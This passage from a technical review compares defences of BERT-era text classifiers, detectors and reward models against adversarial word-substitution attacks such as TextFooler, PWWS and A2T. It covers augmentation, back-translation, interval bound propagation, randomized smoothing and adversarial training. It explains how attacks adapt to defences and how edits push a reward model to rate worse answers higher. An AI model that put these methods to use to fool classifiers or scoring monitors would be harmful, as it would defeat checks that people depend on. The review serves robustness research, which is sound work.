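|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB | 1.7% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
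| TextFooler | Quora | 23.6% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | 0.9% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| BAE | IMDB | 31.0% | 30.6% | 29.1% | 37.9% |
| BAE | Quora | 39.3% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| BAE | SNLI | 22.1% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| PWWS | IMDB | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| PWWS | Quora | 25.1% | 23.1% | 26.3% | 27.7% |
| PWWS | SNLI | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.4% |

With every method, BERT misclassified at least 88% of the IMDB reviews under TextFooler. SSMBA's largest effect in the table was to nearly halve accuracy under TextFooler on Quora.

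Liu and Sun repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Averaged over both models and these three attacks, SSMBA lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, while A2T training raised it by 0.5 and A3 by 3.2. Against these attacks, which have looser rules than Yoo and Qi's, neither SSMBA nor A2T training gave protection on average, and A3 gave only a little.

The choice of test texts slightly favours the unaugmented model, which classified all of them correctly before the attack. An augmented model may have got some wrong even before the attack. SSMBA, for example, lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI by 2.9 points. These errors lower the augmented model's accuracy in the table just as successful attacks would. A bias of a few points could hide only a small benefit from augmentation.

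### Comparing success rates across papers

The two papers report different results even when the dataset, model and attack have the same names. On IMDB, the A2T attack succeeded against ordinary BERT in 42.9% of attempts in Yoo and Qi's tests and 61.2% in Liu and Sun's. After A2T training, the attack's success rate fell to 12.7% in Yoo and Qi's tests and 56.0% in Liu and Sun's. SSMBA lowered the attack's success rate by 13.4 points in one paper and left it practically unchanged in the other.

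The choice of test texts can't explain much of the gap for ordinary BERT, because it classifies 94% of IMDB reviews correctly. The models' training or the attack's settings must have differed, and either can change the success rate greatly. TextFooler succeeded on 98.3% of IMDB reviews in Liu and Sun's test, on 85.0% in Yoo and Qi's, and on only 13.9% after Morris and colleagues tightened its rules on meaning and grammar.

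Measured success also depends on the attack's budget. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that models can look more robust than they are when an attack stops early. They gave their own attacks up to 512 rounds, with 256 edited versions in each, and nearly every attack succeeded. But if an attack works 98% of the time with or without a defence, the success rate can't show whether the defence made the attack harder, so they also counted how many edits each attack needed.

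A change in training can lower one attack's success rate while raising another's, so testing with only one attack can mislead. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT to detect gender bias, and A2T then succeeded on 25.4% of attempts and TextFooler on 66.7%. When they first trained BERT on one related dataset, A2T's rate rose to 33.0% while TextFooler's fell to 64.1%.

An attack success rate of 30% in one paper is therefore not evidence of a better defence than a rate of 60% in another. A safer comparison is between an augmented model and one trained without augmentation in the same paper, tested with the same attack on the same texts. Even then, the size of the improvement may differ in other settings.

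### EDA under attack

Few published studies test EDA against a guided attack, and one of them lacks the comparison that would make it informative. In *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on small subsets of several datasets. They then attacked models trained with three augmentation methods, on IMDB and on SUBJ, a dataset of sentences labelled subjective or objective.

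Classifiers trained with EDA had 22.0% accuracy on SUBJ and 0.0% on IMDB under TextFooler, and 30.0% and 0.0% under PWWS. They were vulnerable to both attacks, but the results include no unaugmented model, so they don't show whether EDA made the classifiers more or less robust.

The sample also seems to have been only 50 texts, although Jin, Lee and colleagues describe it as 10% of each test set, which for IMDB would be 2,500 reviews. On SUBJ, for example, the attack success rate of 76.09% matches 35 successes out of 46, and the 11 texts that withstood attack are 22.0% of 50, the reported accuracy. The other results also correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 50. If the sample was that small, the true accuracy behind the 22.0% could plausibly lie between 13% and 35%.

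The paper's own method generates sentences close to a classifier's decision boundary, where the labels are about equally likely, so it uses information about a model that EDA doesn't use. It scored 36.0% on SUBJ, which is not clearly different from EDA's 22.0% with so few texts, and only 6.0% on IMDB. GPT3-MIX, which has a large language model write new examples, scored 8.0% on SUBJ and 2.0% on IMDB.

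EDA may also have weakened the IMDB classifiers before the attack began. With 10% of the training data, EDA lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 81.6% to 67.3%. Back-translation lowered it to 77.5%, but the attack experiment did not include back-translation.

### Random edits and paraphrases in newer tests

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate resistance to rewording from resistance to attack more clearly. They tested detectors that label a text as written by a person or by a language model. They trained one version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on edited texts and another on paraphrases. They then tested both versions, first on alterations made without consulting the detector and then on guided attacks. The figures are success rates.

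| Alteration or attack | Guided by a model? | Ordinary training | Training on edits | Training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed edits | No | 34.65% | 4.58% | 32.33% |
| Paraphrasing | No | 70.58% | 54.65% | 6.27% |
| TextFooler | Yes | 72.29% | 70.76% | 70.02% |
| BERT-Attack | Yes | 71.49% | 69.34% | 63.52% |
| PWWS | Yes | 61.45% | 48.47% | 49.06% |
| A2T | Yes | 45.47% | 37.45% | 50.10% |
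| T-PGD | Yes | 49.90% | 34.15% | 25.28% |
| GREATER-A | Yes | 96.58% | 87.08% | 84.34% |

Training the detector on paraphrases nearly solved the problem of paraphrasing, and training it on edits did the same for edits, but neither helped much with the other. Both lowered TextFooler's success rate by only about two percentage points. The average number of queries TextFooler needed rose only slightly, from 691 against the ordinary detector to 724 after training on edits and 714 after training on paraphrases.

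The augmented detectors resisted most guided attacks somewhat better than the ordinary detector. The average success rate over all six attacks fell from 66.2% to about 57% or 58%. The paraphrase-trained detector cut the success rate of T-PGD, which alters word vectors and turns them back into text, by almost half. But A2T fooled it more often than it fooled the ordinary detector.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also used rewording as an attack, without querying the detector. Back-translation fooled the ordinary detector in 2.4% of cases, and WordNet substitution did so in 42.6%. Adding back-translated texts to the detector's training data would therefore presumably correct few errors, though the researchers did not test this directly.

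Two other defences in the experiment randomly alter the training text and did far better. RanMask, which hides random words, cut TextFooler's success to 17.4%, and CERT-ED, which deletes them, cut it to 11.1%. But when making predictions, both also classify many randomly altered copies of the input and take a vote, so that no single word has much influence. Their results therefore don't show how much the altered training data contributed by itself.

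Tamber and colleagues tested training on LLM paraphrases in three kinds of text-scoring model. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker orders them by relevance, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. The attacks edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, or a worse answer until it scored higher than the better one. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose edits, while the other attack in the table tests replacements suggested by a masked language model. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

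| Model | Attack | Ordinary training | With paraphrases | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | HotFlip | 100% (16.2) | 100% (16.1) | 100% (20.3) |
| Retriever | Masked language model | 100% (33.9) | 100% (34.1) | 100% (38.5) |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 97.9% (61.8) | 98.3% (55.4) | 95.2% (106) |
| Reranker | Masked language model | 93.8% (87.6) | 94.5% (87.5) | 90.7% (115) |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 95.3% (93.8) | 94.0% (118) | 88.0% (176) |
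| Reward model | Masked language model | 99.3% (48.6) | 98.7% (61.3) | 96.0% (71.4) |

Augmenting with paraphrases made no difference to the retriever and made the reranker slightly easier to attack with HotFlip. The reward model became a little harder to attack, with HotFlip needing about a quarter more steps but still succeeding 94% of the time. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrasing out of their combined defence because its benefits were limited.

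Training on random typing errors and deleted, repeated or swapped words helped more than training on fluent paraphrases. It nearly doubled the number of steps HotFlip needed against the reward model, even though HotFlip makes a different kind of edit, replacing one token with another. The comparison is not quite fair to paraphrasing, because the two methods used different losses. The loss for random edits penalised the model whenever an edit raised a text's score, which is what the attacks try to do, while the loss for paraphrases only encouraged similar scores for a text and its paraphrase.

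Training on paraphrases again helps detectors of machine-written text when they are tested on paraphrases. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on unaltered text did much worse on paraphrased text, while training on texts paraphrased once kept their performance steady. Training on texts paraphrased twice added very little, so more drastic rewording doesn't necessarily make better training data, even when the detector only has to withstand rewording.

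### Back-translation during pretraining

Models can also train on back-translated text before fine-tuning. In *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2021) continued pretraining BERT and RoBERTa on the task's texts without their labels, then on 20 back-translated copies of each text. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on the original labelled examples. Because the models only learn to predict hidden words during pretraining, a translation that reverses a review's opinion does not create a wrong label.

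The method modestly improved clean accuracy. With 5,000 labelled IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.3%, although extra pretraining on the original reviews alone raised it to 93.0%. When Lee and colleagues replaced the back-translations with EDA copies, accuracy was 92.7%, slightly lower than with the original reviews alone.

They then tested robustness on texts altered in five ways: random WordNet synonyms, random character errors, changed names and numbers, and two kinds of back-translation. The models pretrained on back-translations generally did better than the others. The gains were clearest on back-translated test texts, which came from the same translation system as the training copies.

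None of these alterations depend on the model's errors. Lee and colleagues did not run a guided attack, so their results measure robustness to variation rather than to an adversary.

### Back-translating the input

A defender can also back-translate each text before classifying it, without changing the classifier. Translation tends to produce common wordings, so it may well replace the unusual word that an attack depends on.

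In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six attacks against BERT on short film reviews, then translated the resulting adversarial examples into Spanish, German or French and back. On average, over 66% of the examples stopped working after translation through at least one of the languages. TextFooler's examples failed most often and BAE's least often.

That figure somewhat overstates the defence's success, because it counts an example as defeated if any of the three translations restores the correct label. A defender doesn't know in advance which one will. Even for TextFooler, the attack that back-translation countered best, about 51% of the examples still worked after translation through any one of the three languages.

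*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) tests the same idea with a large language model that paraphrases, summarises or back-translates the input. The experiment creates altered texts with four attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, then measures the classifier's accuracy after the language model has reworded them. In both papers' basic tests, the attack searches for the classifier's errors without the rewording step in place.

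An attacker who knows about the translation step can include it in the search. Bhandari and Chen modified TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger (which changes both words and characters) to translate every candidate text and keep only those that still fooled BERT. On average, the modified attacks succeeded on about 30% fewer texts than the original attacks, but all of their examples fooled BERT even after translation through the chosen languages.

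Translation forced the attacks to change more of the text. On Yelp, the share of words that TextFooler changed rose from 41.4% to 56.3%, and changing that many words may well alter a review's meaning. Letting the attack try more replacement words also produced more examples that survived translation.

The attacker also does not need to know exactly which language the defender will use. When Bhandari and Chen designed examples to survive translation through two of the three languages, between 67% and 74% also survived translation through the third.

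## Augmentation with the same edits the attack uses

Back-translation and SSMBA may give weak protection because they don't use the target model's errors, because they mostly make different edits from the attacks, or both. SSMBA did comparatively well against an attack that also fills gaps with a masked language model, which suggests that the choice of edits matters.

Attack-matched augmentation draws random edits from the attack's own perturbation set but doesn't run the attack's search. It can help show whether conventional augmentation fails because it makes the wrong edits or because it samples them at random. If a model trained this way withstands the attack, the wrong edits are the main cause. If the attack still succeeds, random sampling is part of the cause.

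### Random substitutes from the attack's own list

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran this test on IMDB and SNLI in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They gave each word a list of up to eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours among the same kind of adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses. An attacker could replace every word in a text at once, as long as each substitute was on the original word's list and did not make the surrounding text much less probable according to a language model. Under these rules, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants.

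The augmentation added four random variants of each training example. Each word had an equal chance of staying the same or becoming any one of its substitutes, so a word with eight substitutes changed in eight out of nine copies on average. EDA, by comparison, changes about one word in ten. The augmentation didn't apply the language model check that the attack uses, so its substitutes included all of the attack's and some others.

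The classifiers were small networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, combines the vectors of all the words in a text, ignoring their order. A convolutional network (CNN) processes short runs of neighbouring words. The attack was Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, run for 40 rounds with a population of 60 altered texts. On SNLI it could change only the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy under attack. Certified training, in the last column, minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

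| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | With random substitutes | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6% | 34.6% | 70.5% |
| IMDB | CNN | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| SNLI | Attention model | 40.3% | 70.8% | 73.7% |

On IMDB, augmenting with random substitutes raised the CNN's accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%, so training on the edits the attack uses clearly helps. But certified training covered the same substitutes and reached 75%. The 40-point gap must come from how the training used the substitutes, so training on the wrong edits can't fully explain why augmentation leaves models vulnerable.

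On SNLI, random substitutes did almost as well as certified training, with a best accuracy of 71% compared with 75%. Ordinary training reached 41%. SNLI's hypotheses average eight words, so an attacker has few words to combine, and four randomly edited copies probably cover much of what the classifier needs to learn. For short texts, then, model-agnostic augmentation seems to fail mostly because it uses the wrong edits.

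Jia and colleagues varied the number of augmented copies per IMDB review from one to 64. More copies made the CNN somewhat more robust, but never nearly as robust as the certified CNN. The attack could still defeat the augmented CNN by combining many substitutions, whereas against the certified CNN it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

The augmented CNN was also usually confident before it failed. In 87% of successful attacks, it had scored the correct label above 0.7 on the original review. The figure was 92% for the ordinary CNN and 14% for the certified one, which failed mostly on reviews where its confidence was already low.

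### Interval bound propagation

Certified training calculates an upper bound on the loss across all variants and trains the network to lower that bound, rather than sampling variants or searching for bad ones. The calculation is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and researchers first used it for image classifiers.

Consider an invented review that consists of the single word "perfect", with "flawless" and "spotless" as its substitutes. Real word vectors have hundreds of components, but here each has two, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The network computes two intermediate values and a score:

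$$h_1 = 2v_1 - v_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; v_2 - v_1), \qquad s = h_1 - 2h_2$$

A score above zero means "positive".

| Word | Vector (*v*₁, *v*₂) | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| flawless | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| spotless | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 |

The network labels all three words correctly. With only three variants, it is easy to check each one, but nobody can check 10³¹. IBP instead follows these steps:

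1. **Draw a box around the vectors.** The smallest value of *v*₁ is 0.4 and the largest is 1.0. For *v*₂, the limits are 0.2 and 0.6. All three words lie inside this rectangle.
2. **Carry the limits through the first layer.** The lowest possible *h*₁ combines the smallest *v*₁ with the largest *v*₂, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest is 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. In the same way, *v*₂ − *v*₁ lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
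3. **Carry them through to the score.** The lowest possible score is 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2, and the highest is 1.8.
4. **Turn the lowest score into a loss.** A score of *s* gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−*s*)) on a positive review. At −0.2, the loss is 0.80, so no variant can have a higher loss than that.

The lowest score is −0.2, so IBP can't guarantee the right label, even though the network gets every variant right. That score occurs at the corner of the box at (0.4, 0.6), where there is no word. The true worst case is "spotless", with a loss of 0.47. IBP's bound is therefore safe but sometimes too pessimistic.

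Training can make the bound less pessimistic. If *L_i* is the ordinary loss on text *i* and *U_i* is the upper bound from IBP, certified training minimises

$$\sum_i \left[(1-\kappa)\,L_i(\theta) + \kappa\,U_i(\theta)\right]$$

The weight κ sets how much the bound counts relative to the ordinary loss. Jia and colleagues used κ = 0.8 on IMDB. The ordinary loss on "perfect" is 0.15 and the bound is 0.80, so the example contributes 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.80, or about 0.67, to the training loss.

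Suppose training moves the vector for "flawless" from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.3). The box then shrinks to 0.2–0.3 in the second direction, *h*₂ is always zero, and the lowest possible score rises to 0.5. The network now has a certificate, a proof that no allowed substitution changes the label it assigns. The layer that rearranges the word vectors before IBP draws the boxes was essential. Without it, the CNN never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy, the share of texts that have such a proof.

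A longer review has one box for each word. The network processes all the boxes in a single pass, computing a lower and an upper limit for each value, so the work doesn't grow with the number of combinations. Jia and colleagues also derived limits for the multiplications and attention scores inside LSTMs and attention models. They started training with smaller boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by about five points.

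The trained CNN was certified robust on 74.2% of the IMDB test reviews and classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack. A stronger search with the same substitutes would therefore lower its accuracy by less than one point.

The CNN trained on random substitutes has no such assurance. It scored 35.2% under attack, but IBP certified only 0.3% of the reviews. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures, and IBP can't narrow the range because its bounds are often very loose for networks that weren't trained on them. SNLI leaves the same uncertainty, since the augmented attention model scored 70.8% under attack but had certificates for only 1.4% of the pairs. A better search might show that augmentation worked less well on SNLI than the 70.8% suggests.

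### The cost and limits of certified training

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered text. The CNN's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 83% to 79%. The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making the network larger did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

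Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Checking the finished network by computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Giving a word and all its substitutes the same vector would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness, since replacing one with another could not affect the prediction. But it would also give words with very different meanings the same vector, because substitutes have substitutes of their own. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

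IBP is also hard to apply to larger networks. Its limits tend to widen with each layer, as they began to in the small example after only two, which probably explains why the LSTM did worse than the CNN. BERT adds another difficulty because it splits words into pieces, and a substitute may have more pieces than the original word. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, therefore consider IBP unsuitable for models that read pieces of words or single characters. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that certified training with IBP did not yet scale to large models and datasets.

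### Guarantees for BERT from random substitution

Ye and colleagues obtained guarantees for BERT by another method, which substitutes words at random both in training and in classification. To classify a text, their system makes many copies, replacing every word with a random choice from that word's set of related words, which usually has 100 members. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label.

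The guarantee works because synonyms have similar sets. If an attacker replaces "perfect" with "flawless", the system will draw its random replacements from a slightly different set of 100 words, but most of the words will be the same. Suppose a review has three replaceable words, and for each one at least 95 of the 100 words stay in the set whichever synonym the attacker picks. The attacker can then change a label's share of the votes by at most

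$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

If 80% of the random copies of the original review get the label "positive", at least 65.7% of the copies will still get it after any attack, so "positive" will remain the majority label. The system estimates the 80% from a sample of copies, so its guarantee has a small, known chance of error.

On IMDB, this method gave a CNN 81.16% certified accuracy, compared with 79.74% for the IBP method of Jia and colleagues with the same synonym lists. The IBP figure differs from the 74.2% in the original experiment because that experiment used different lists. With random substitution, BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy. Ordinary BERT fell from 91% accuracy on clean text to 20.1% under TextFooler. The guarantees were much weaker on Amazon reviews, where the CNN reached 24.92% with random substitution and 14.00% with IBP.

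Set size has to be a compromise. With 20 words in each set, the CNN's certified accuracy on IMDB was 65.58%, because replacing a word changed too much of its set. With 1,000 words, the random copies were so unlike the original that even clean accuracy fell to 67.54%.

Voting works with any classifier, so it is much easier than IBP to use with pretrained models. However, the model has to process each input many times.

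Both IBP and the synonym-based vote guarantee only that substitutions from a fixed list won't change the label. They don't cover an attacker who uses a word outside the list, inserts a phrase or misspells a word. Any mistakes in the list also carry over to the guarantees. If "lukewarm" is listed as a substitute for "warm", the certified classifier must treat a lukewarm film as favourably as a warm one.

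### Hauser and colleagues' augmentation experiment

Hauser and colleagues tested attack-matched augmentation on BERT, with AG News and Yelp. For each batch of training texts, their procedure did the following:

1. It used BERT's current gradients to find the 40% of words that mattered most, leaving out stop words.
2. It listed every word whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original, the same limit that TextFooler uses.
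3. It picked a random replacement from each list, giving more distant words a higher probability because attacks tend to favour them.
4. It added the altered texts to the batch with their original labels.

The procedure is only partly model-agnostic, since it uses BERT's gradients to decide which words to replace. But it chooses the replacements without querying BERT, and it doesn't check whether the altered text fools BERT.

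The table compares this augmentation with two kinds of adversarial training. The simpler one runs TextFooler on the whole training set once, then trains a new model on the original and adversarial examples together. The other uses a faster attack to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler's success | AG News: time | Yelp: TextFooler's success | Yelp: time |
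|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.99% | 19 min | 90.47% | 32 min |
| Random substitutes | 52.37% | 5 h 33 min | 29.79% | 9 h 8 min |
| Adversarial examples made once | 56.20% | 45 h 14 min | 95.12% | 56 h 53 min |
| Adversarial examples made throughout | 34.54% | 160 h 15 min | 59.52% | 107 h 56 min |

Random substitutes cut TextFooler's success rate by 33 points on AG News and 61 on Yelp. Yoo and Qi measured an average reduction of only three or four points for back-translation, although the attacks and datasets differ. Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94.57% to 94.82% on AG News and falling from 97.31% to 97.10% on Yelp.

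On AG News, where both methods ran for 12 passes through the data, adversarial examples made throughout training protected BERT better than random substitutes did, but took 29 times as long. This is the fairest comparison in the experiment, and it suggests that searching for the model's errors protects it more than randomly sampling the same kinds of edits does.

On Yelp, augmentation with random substitutes did better than either kind of adversarial training. But Hauser and colleagues lacked the computing time to train the more compute-intensive kind to convergence, so they stopped it after five passes. The result therefore shows that augmentation was the better use of limited computing time on Yelp, but not which method would do better without that limit.

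The kind of adversarial training that takes less compute failed on Yelp, where TextFooler's success rose slightly. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the adversarial examples contain few changes to learn from. On Yelp, 26% of these examples changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News, but the augmentation always replaced many words at once.

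The augmentation also helped against attacks that choose substitute words differently. The table gives success rates for versions of PWWS and BERT-Attack limited to substitutes with a word similarity of at least 0.5, and for TextFooler with its sentence check corrected.

| Attack | AG News: ordinary | AG News: augmented | Yelp: ordinary | Yelp: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, restricted | 16.38% | 10.73% | 33.26% | 10.52% |
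| BERT-Attack, restricted | 20.72% | 18.61% | 49.53% | 16.49% |
| TextFooler, corrected | 24.95% | 16.11% | 49.22% | 13.74% |

The benefit was again much larger on Yelp. With about 1,000 test texts, the two-point change for BERT-Attack on AG News is too small to count as an improvement. Because of the similarity limit, all three attacks use words from the augmentation's lists, so the results don't measure how well the augmentation protects against other words.

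The experiment did not include a version that replaced words at random positions, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed. The augmented model also trained for 12 passes and the ordinary one for two, and the longer training may account for part of the difference.

This experiment is also in tension with the same paper's criticism of the attacks. If most of TextFooler's substitutions change the meaning of a text, many of the augmented texts have changed meanings, and BERT learned to ignore those changes. Hauser and colleagues accept that a text with 40% of its words replaced may not be a valid input, and say they allow so many changes only because the attacks do.

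They also added a vote, in which the augmented BERT classified eight randomly altered versions of each text. This reduced TextFooler's success to 3.93% on AG News and 4.37% on Yelp. But the attack had searched for errors without the vote, so an attacker who queried the whole system might do better. Unlike the voting method of Ye and colleagues, this one has no guarantee.

### Syntactic paraphrases

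Huang and Chang used the same kind of edit for augmentation and attack, but generated the edits with different systems. They trained BERT-era classifiers on sentences restructured by SynPG, then tested them on sentences restructured by SCPN, the older paraphrase generator. SCPN made five versions of each test sentence, and the attack counted as successful if the classifier got at least one wrong.

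The share of predictions that the attack could change fell from 46.7% to 39.6% on short film reviews, from 52.8% to 35.5% on a paraphrase-recognition task, and from 58.3% to 33.9% on RTE, a small dataset for the same kind of inference task as SNLI. Training on one generator's paraphrases therefore gave some protection against another's.

This test is fairly easy, because the attack has only five ready-made candidates, while a guided search makes hundreds or thousands of queries. Even so, the attack worked on at least a third of the examples in every task. Much of the remaining vulnerability therefore can't come from augmenting with the wrong general kind of edit.

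The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4 points. On RTE, it fell from 63.2% to 60.7%, and always guessing one of the two labels would score about 50%. A classifier that relies less on its input changes its predictions less often, which would count as robustness here. Some of SCPN's paraphrases may also have changed the correct label.

### Typing errors

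*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) shows how closely training edits need to match test edits when nobody is searching for the model's weaknesses. The paper tests several edits to the source text, including keyboard typos, which replace one letter in each word with a neighbouring key, and natural errors, which are real misspellings. The French misspellings came from Wikipedia's edit history. One of the translation systems averages the vectors of a word's letters, so scrambling the letters has no effect on it. The table gives this system's BLEU scores for French to English.

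| Training text | Clean or scrambled test text | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| With keyboard typos | 31.88 | 29.75 | 13.16 |
| With natural errors | 26.94 | 5.30 | 27.49 |
| With both | 31.30 | 26.94 | 24.24 |

Training on keyboard typos raised the score by 25 points on keyboard typos but by less than one on natural errors. Training on natural errors helped with natural errors but barely with keyboard typos. The system needed both kinds of error in training to handle both. The German results were less clear, because training on keyboard typos lowered the score even on clean text, from 27.53 to 10.04, so the training itself seems to have gone badly.

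Training edits do not always have to match the test errors closely, though. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) used only random edits to train a system that read the letters of each word in order, then tested it on natural errors. They left 60% of the training words clean and made one edit to each of the others, with letter deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps in equal proportions.

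On German test text with as many natural errors as possible, affecting 39% of its words, the system scored 12.49 after clean training and 23.34 after training with random typos. The increase recovered half of the loss caused by the errors. The French system recovered somewhat less and the Czech system about a fifth. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in all three languages.

The choice of random edits made a large difference. Used alone, deletions raised the German score by 4.9 points and insertions raised it by 2.5, while substitutions lowered it slightly. Leaving deletions out of the full mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions work because they shift the letters that follow, which forces the network to rely less on exact positions. Belinkov and Bisk used neither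 edit in their synthetic errors, which may be why training on those errors did not carry over to natural ones.

The random typos did not help with Reddit posts. French-to-English scores rose from 23.6 to 24.1, but English-to-French scores fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Reddit posts differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary, grammar and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and a single random typo would never produce these differences.

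The experiments with typing errors therefore support the view that augmentation often fails because it makes the wrong edits. They also show that training on edits different from the attack's can work if it teaches the model to ignore the right kind of variation. But the people who made the natural errors were not trying to break a translation system, so these experiments don't measure how much more damage an attacker's search would do.

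### Distracting sentences in question answering

An attack on a question-answering system can insert a misleading sentence into a passage without changing the original words. AddSent is a version of SQuAD, a dataset of questions with passages that contain the answers, in which each passage has an added sentence. The added sentence resembles an answer but is about something else. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested whether a wider variety of misleading sentences would make better training data.

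They trained two sizes of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, on a mixture of 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent examples. They then added 715 examples with new kinds of distracting sentences to the 1,779 from AddSent. The new sentences were paraphrases, negations, statements about the wrong person or thing, and statements with misleading numbers. For a question about the year the Eiffel Tower was built, one added sentence mentions 1887 as an alternative figure. The table gives the share of AddSent questions for which the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

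| Training | ELECTRA-small | ELECTRA-base |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 53.99% | 68.90% |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 66.57% | 88.43% |
| SQuAD, AddSent and the new sentences | 63.48% | 86.12% |

Training on the kind of edit AddSent uses helped a lot, and adding other kinds reduced the benefit by two or three points. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that the new sentences diluted the more useful ones. But when AddSent examples made up half of the training data, adding the new sentences raised the small model's score from only 45.62% to 52.13%.

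The study is a university course project with few training runs per setting, so a difference of two or three points may be chance. The paper also doesn't explain how the AddSent training examples were kept apart from the test examples, and any overlap would inflate the scores. At most, the results suggest that variety is a poor substitute for the attack's own edits when the attack is already known. AddSent was the only adversarial test, so the results don't show whether the new sentences would have helped against paraphrased, negated or numerical distractors. This matters in practice because models may fail to generalise to unseen adversarial patterns, according to several studies that Wang and colleagues cite.

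## Training on examples found by attacking a model

Training on random substitutes from the attack's own list made classifiers more robust, but on long reviews they were still far less robust than classifiers with certified training. Adversarial training searches for texts that fool the model instead of sampling substitutes at random. It attacks the model during training and adds the texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels.

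Yoo and Qi write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\right]$$

Here *A*(θ, *x*, *y*) is the altered text that the attack returns, and α weights the loss on it. Yoo and Qi set α to 1. Unlike the distribution *q* in conventional augmentation, the attack *A* depends on θ, so the altered texts change as the model learns. The second term roughly approximates the worst-case loss, because an attack finds a variant with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest.

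### How A2T trains a model

Adversarial training for images usually makes new adversarial examples for every small batch of training data. This is hard to do with text, because many attacks run extra neural networks to suggest words or compare meanings, and these compete with the model for the graphics card's memory. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), therefore attacks the model only between epochs, which are full passes through the training data:

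1. Train the model for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack the current model on one text after another. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Stop when the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set, or when no texts are left.
4. Train for one epoch on the original and adversarial examples together.
5. Discard the adversarial examples and return to step 2, for three adversarial epochs in all.

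Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews. They varied the number of adversarial examples in each adversarial epoch from zero to 100% of that total, and 20%, or 4,000 examples, gave the most robust model.

Two choices make A2T fast enough to use in training. It ranks words by their gradients instead of deleting each one in turn, and it averages the importance of the pieces when BERT splits a word. It also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can use up to 9 GB of memory, with a version of DistilBERT that is trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings and needs a tenth of the memory. A2T attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, about a third of TextFooler's time.

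Collecting 4,000 examples would still take about 15 hours at six seconds per review and a success rate of 43%, the rate for ordinary BERT on test reviews. Each new example also takes more attempts as the model becomes harder to fool.

### A2T against attacks it did not train on

A2T training lowered the A2T attack's success rate by 21 percentage points on average. Attacks not used in training are a fairer test. The table gives their success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

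| Held-out attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
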